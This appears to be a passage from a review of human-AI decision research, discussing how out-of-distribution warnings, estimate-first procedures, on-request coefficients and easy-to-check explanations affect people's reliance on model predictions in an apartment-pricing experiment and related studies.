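Even without a warning, people may notice some cases unlike those a model was trained on. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) trained linear models on two datasets about defendants but left out the youngest defendants. About 1,300 people per dataset then predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release or offend again. Half of their cases came from the age group left out of training, for which the models were about ten percentage points less accurate. Nobody told participants which cases these were.

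In the data on pretrial release, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. Catching the model's errors can't fully explain this drop, because it also occurred among participants who never saw the model's predictions. People's predictions about young defendants may differ from the model's whether or not the model is wrong. Participants who had seen the model's advice or training examples also agreed less often with its correct predictions about young defendants.

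In another task, people guessed someone's profession from a short biography, with help from a model trained on longer ones. They were no better at rejecting the model's mistakes on texts that were unfamiliar to it. People's sense of what is unfamiliar to a model is therefore not a reliable way to catch its mistakes.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied people who knew that a model's cases had shifted away from its training data. The 2021 health study took a similar approach and showed people a score for how familiar the input was. When the score was low, they trusted the prediction less and were less willing to base a medical decision on it. That is the intended reaction, but people can become more cautious without making better decisions.

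In a more recent paper, *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues measured the decisions themselves. They suspected that people correct an AI's predictions by similar amounts whether a case is ordinary or unusual. For instance, if a prediction should be lowered by $20,000 in an ordinary case and by $200,000 in an unusual one, a user might lower both by $80,000, which is too much for the first and far too little for the second.

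In one experiment, participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases were 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar cases reduced this distance by 35 percent on average. An "endorsement", which told people that a case was familiar, reduced it by 28 percent, and the two together reduced it by 49 percent.

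These improvements are large, but they don't solve the whole problem. If the people in the second experiment started out as far off as those in the first, then with both messages they would still have been 24 to 41 percent further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages still helped when a case lay only slightly outside the range of the training data.

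The warnings in these experiments flagged individual values that were unusual for the AI, but apartment 12 is odd only in how its values combine. Endorsements carry an extra risk, because one would have encouraged people to accept the model's price for the ordinary-looking three-bedroom that it undervalued by $560,000.

A warning's content may matter as much as its presence. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends short descriptions of where an AI fails, which should tell users whether to rely on the AI and how to correct its mistakes. The paper cites the apartment study's finding about information overload as a reason to keep the descriptions simple.

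By that standard, the outlier message in Experiment 4 was incomplete. It said that the layout was unusual, but not that the model tends to overprice such layouts or by roughly how much. People who saw it still did not correct most of the likely overpricing. A message such as "The model usually prices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms too high" is about as short and tells people which way to adjust the price. It could also give the typical amount of overpricing, if the company has enough past sales to estimate it.

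Experiment 4 remains the closest test of a warning alongside visible coefficients. The health study used deep-learning models, whose workings users can't read.

### The user's own estimate first

Someone who estimates an apartment's price before seeing the model has already looked at the apartment and has her own estimate to compare with the model's. Goldstein and colleagues also cite research in which making a prediction and then getting feedback helped people remember and understand data.

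Experiment 3 is encouraging because people priced all the apartments before seeing the model, and visible coefficients did not measurably reduce their corrections to its prediction for apartment 12. But the procedure differed from Experiment 1 in several other ways. For example, the unusual apartments appeared at random points in the first round instead of at the end. A clean test would repeat Experiment 1 but ask a random half of the participants for a price before showing them the model.

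Even a perfect first estimate would help little if people then gave the model's price its usual weight. In Experiment 3, people moved about 0.6 of the way from their own estimate to the model's on ordinary apartments. Suppose apartment 12 is worth $816,000 and a participant estimates exactly that. If she then moves 0.6 of the way to the model's price of $1.5 million, she ends up at about $1.23 million, barely better than the $1.25 million average in BB-8 in Experiment 1, where nobody gave an estimate first.

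To catch a mistake, a user has to treat a large gap between her own estimate and the model's as a sign that something is wrong. That is difficult, because large gaps also occur when the model is right. On ordinary apartments, people without a model missed the sale price by $331,000 on average, about twice the model's error. A user who trusted her own estimate whenever the gap was large would reject many good predictions.

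In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this procedure and two others also meant to make people think. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI recommended replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

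Some participants saw this advice immediately, with or without a note about the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and some got no advice at all. The others had one of three designs:

- They chose first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

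People with these three designs followed wrong advice significantly less often than people who saw the advice and its explanation immediately. But they still followed some wrong advice when they would have chosen better without the AI.

The main result combines the three designs, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from answering first. The six groups averaged about 33 of the 199 people each, which is few for comparing one design with another.

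The designs that most reduced reliance on wrong advice also got the worst ratings from users, who found them harder to use and trusted them less. A company that goes by user ratings might therefore choose the design that protects users least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The extra time can also add up, since a 30-second wait for each of 12 apartments comes to six minutes.

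Professionals may object more strongly to such interruptions. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing AI findings to 19 veterinary radiologists from the start with showing the findings only after the radiologist had made a provisional decision. It concludes that AI advice may help most when it disrupts people's thinking least, which is a reason to be careful with procedures that deliberately interrupt.

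*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a more recent study of experts, looks more favorable. Specialists marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, with help from an AI. Assistance that showed something of how the AI worked did particularly well as a check on scoring that an expert had already done. Experts who used it this way were often more accurate than the AI alone on counts that matter clinically, but usually not on individual arousals.

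Working first and checking afterwards evidently doesn't make all experts use the AI's advice in the same way. On the study's measure of how far they took up the AI's corrections, the median was about 46 percent, but individual experts ranged from 10 to 78 percent. At least one scorer relied on the AI too much and accepted false detections.

Transparent models pose a special problem for this procedure because users can learn a short formula, as people in the pilot for Experiment 3 seem to have done. An appraiser who uses the same two coefficients every day may then repeat the model's mistake in her supposedly independent estimate. Collecting all the estimates before anyone sees the model works once, but not for someone who has already used the model for months. Hiding the formula most of the time might slow the learning.

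### A formula behind a button

If the formula appears only on request, everyone starts with a black box. The results for apartment 12 in Experiment 1 give a rough idea of what to expect. People with the two-feature model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million when they saw the coefficients and $1.36 million when they did not. If a quarter of users opened the formula and it affected them in the same way, the average would be

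0.25 × $1.48 million + 0.75 × $1.36 million = $1.39 million

Showing the coefficients only on request would remove most of the harm they cause, and anyone who wanted to inspect or challenge the model could still do so. But people would catch no more mistakes than with an ordinary black box, unless those who opened the formula used it better than the participants who always had it in front of them.

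Whether hiding a model's coefficients until the user clicks helps people catch mistakes depends on who chooses to open them. The click-for-advice design in the meal experiment doesn't test this, because it hid both the recommendation and the explanation. With only the coefficients hidden, users would still see the model's predicted price and could anchor on it without ever clicking.

Liu and colleagues offer more direct evidence from linear models. Their basic display used colors to show which features pushed the prediction up or down. They left the coefficients out of this display because they thought the numbers would burden users without helping much. The interactive version added a table of coefficients and a console where people could change a defendant's features and see how the prediction changed.

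In a pilot, the team watched 15 people use the displays while thinking aloud. Those with the console tended either to hardly touch it without prompting or to play with it at great length. One participant tried it on the first few examples to learn how the AI made decisions, and felt no need for it after that. Another understood how the console worked but did not know what to do with it. In response, the team added a video with an example, and a reminder that showed people how often they had used the console.

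In the main experiments, the interactive version did not make people significantly more accurate or less likely to accept wrong predictions, whether the cases were familiar or not. People who used it took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. In both tasks about defendants, they were still more likely to call the assistance useful. They were also more likely to name personal characteristics as important to their decisions, such as age in one dataset and race and sex in the other. Liu and colleagues worry that the interactive version reinforced people's existing biases.

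The bike-rental experiment by Kruschel and colleagues also offered help on request, although the model's curves were always visible. During practice, people could consult the chatbot or the fixed list of answers. They made only modest use of this help, even though they knew that the model was flawed and that accurate predictions would later earn them a bonus. The team plans to encourage more use in its full study.

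None of these studies shows that the people who need the details are the ones who open them, and there is good reason to doubt it. A user who has overlooked the single bedroom in apartment 12 doesn't question the price, so she has no reason to click, and a user who has noticed it already suspects a mistake and needs the formula less. An automatic warning could help by opening the relevant part of the formula only when a case is unusual, but this combination still needs to be tested.

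### When an answer is cheap to check

Buçinca and colleagues argue that evaluating every explanation takes more effort than people want to spend, so people form a general opinion of how good the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that opinion. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check.

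For example, finding the way out of a large maze takes a long time, but if an AI draws its proposed route on the maze, a person can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. A written description of the same route might be just as accurate, but checking it would be almost as much work as solving the maze.

The idea can be written as a simple inequality. A person has reason to check a prediction if

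p × d × L > c

where p is the chance she gives to its being wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is what she would lose by accepting it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a bank employee thinks that 2 percent of valuations are badly wrong, that a check finds half of these, and that each one would cost the bank $50,000. A check is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $500, so ten minutes of work is easily justified.

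Participants in the apartment experiments, by contrast, received the same payment whatever they answered, so they had no financial reason to check. In Experiment 1, they had also seen 20 predictions, none of them absurd, before they reached the two unusual apartments, which made a very large error seem unlikely. They would check a prediction only if doing so took almost no effort.

A list of coefficients makes it easy to check whether the model's output follows from its formula. But the arithmetic for apartment 12 is correct, so a person who checks it finds nothing wrong and may become more confident in the price. To find the real error, she has to judge whether a third bathroom in 726 square feet is worth $350,000, and the list includes nothing to compare that amount with. For this kind of mistake, coefficients give people more to read but leave d close to zero.

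Someone who knows the market well can make the comparison herself, so the same list can be useful to an expert who reviews the model before release but of little use to a layperson who sees one apartment at a time.

Other displays would meet the condition better, such as one that shows the sale prices of similar apartments. The ordinary one-bedroom with 750 square feet and one bathroom sold for $849,000, and apartment 11, with the same floor area and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000. Next to those prices, a prediction of $1.5 million for apartment 12 looks wrong at a glance. This display makes the prediction easy to check without explaining the model.

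Another display could use the coefficients to show a comparison: "With one bathroom instead of three, the model would price this apartment at $816,000." The user would then only have to judge whether two more bathrooms in the same space could be worth $700,000. Liu and colleagues' participants could use the console to make such comparisons themselves, and this did not improve their performance, but they had to think of the right change to try. The team therefore suggests that the program should propose the comparison. Goldstein and colleagues tested neither display, and both would fit easily into the design of Experiment 4.
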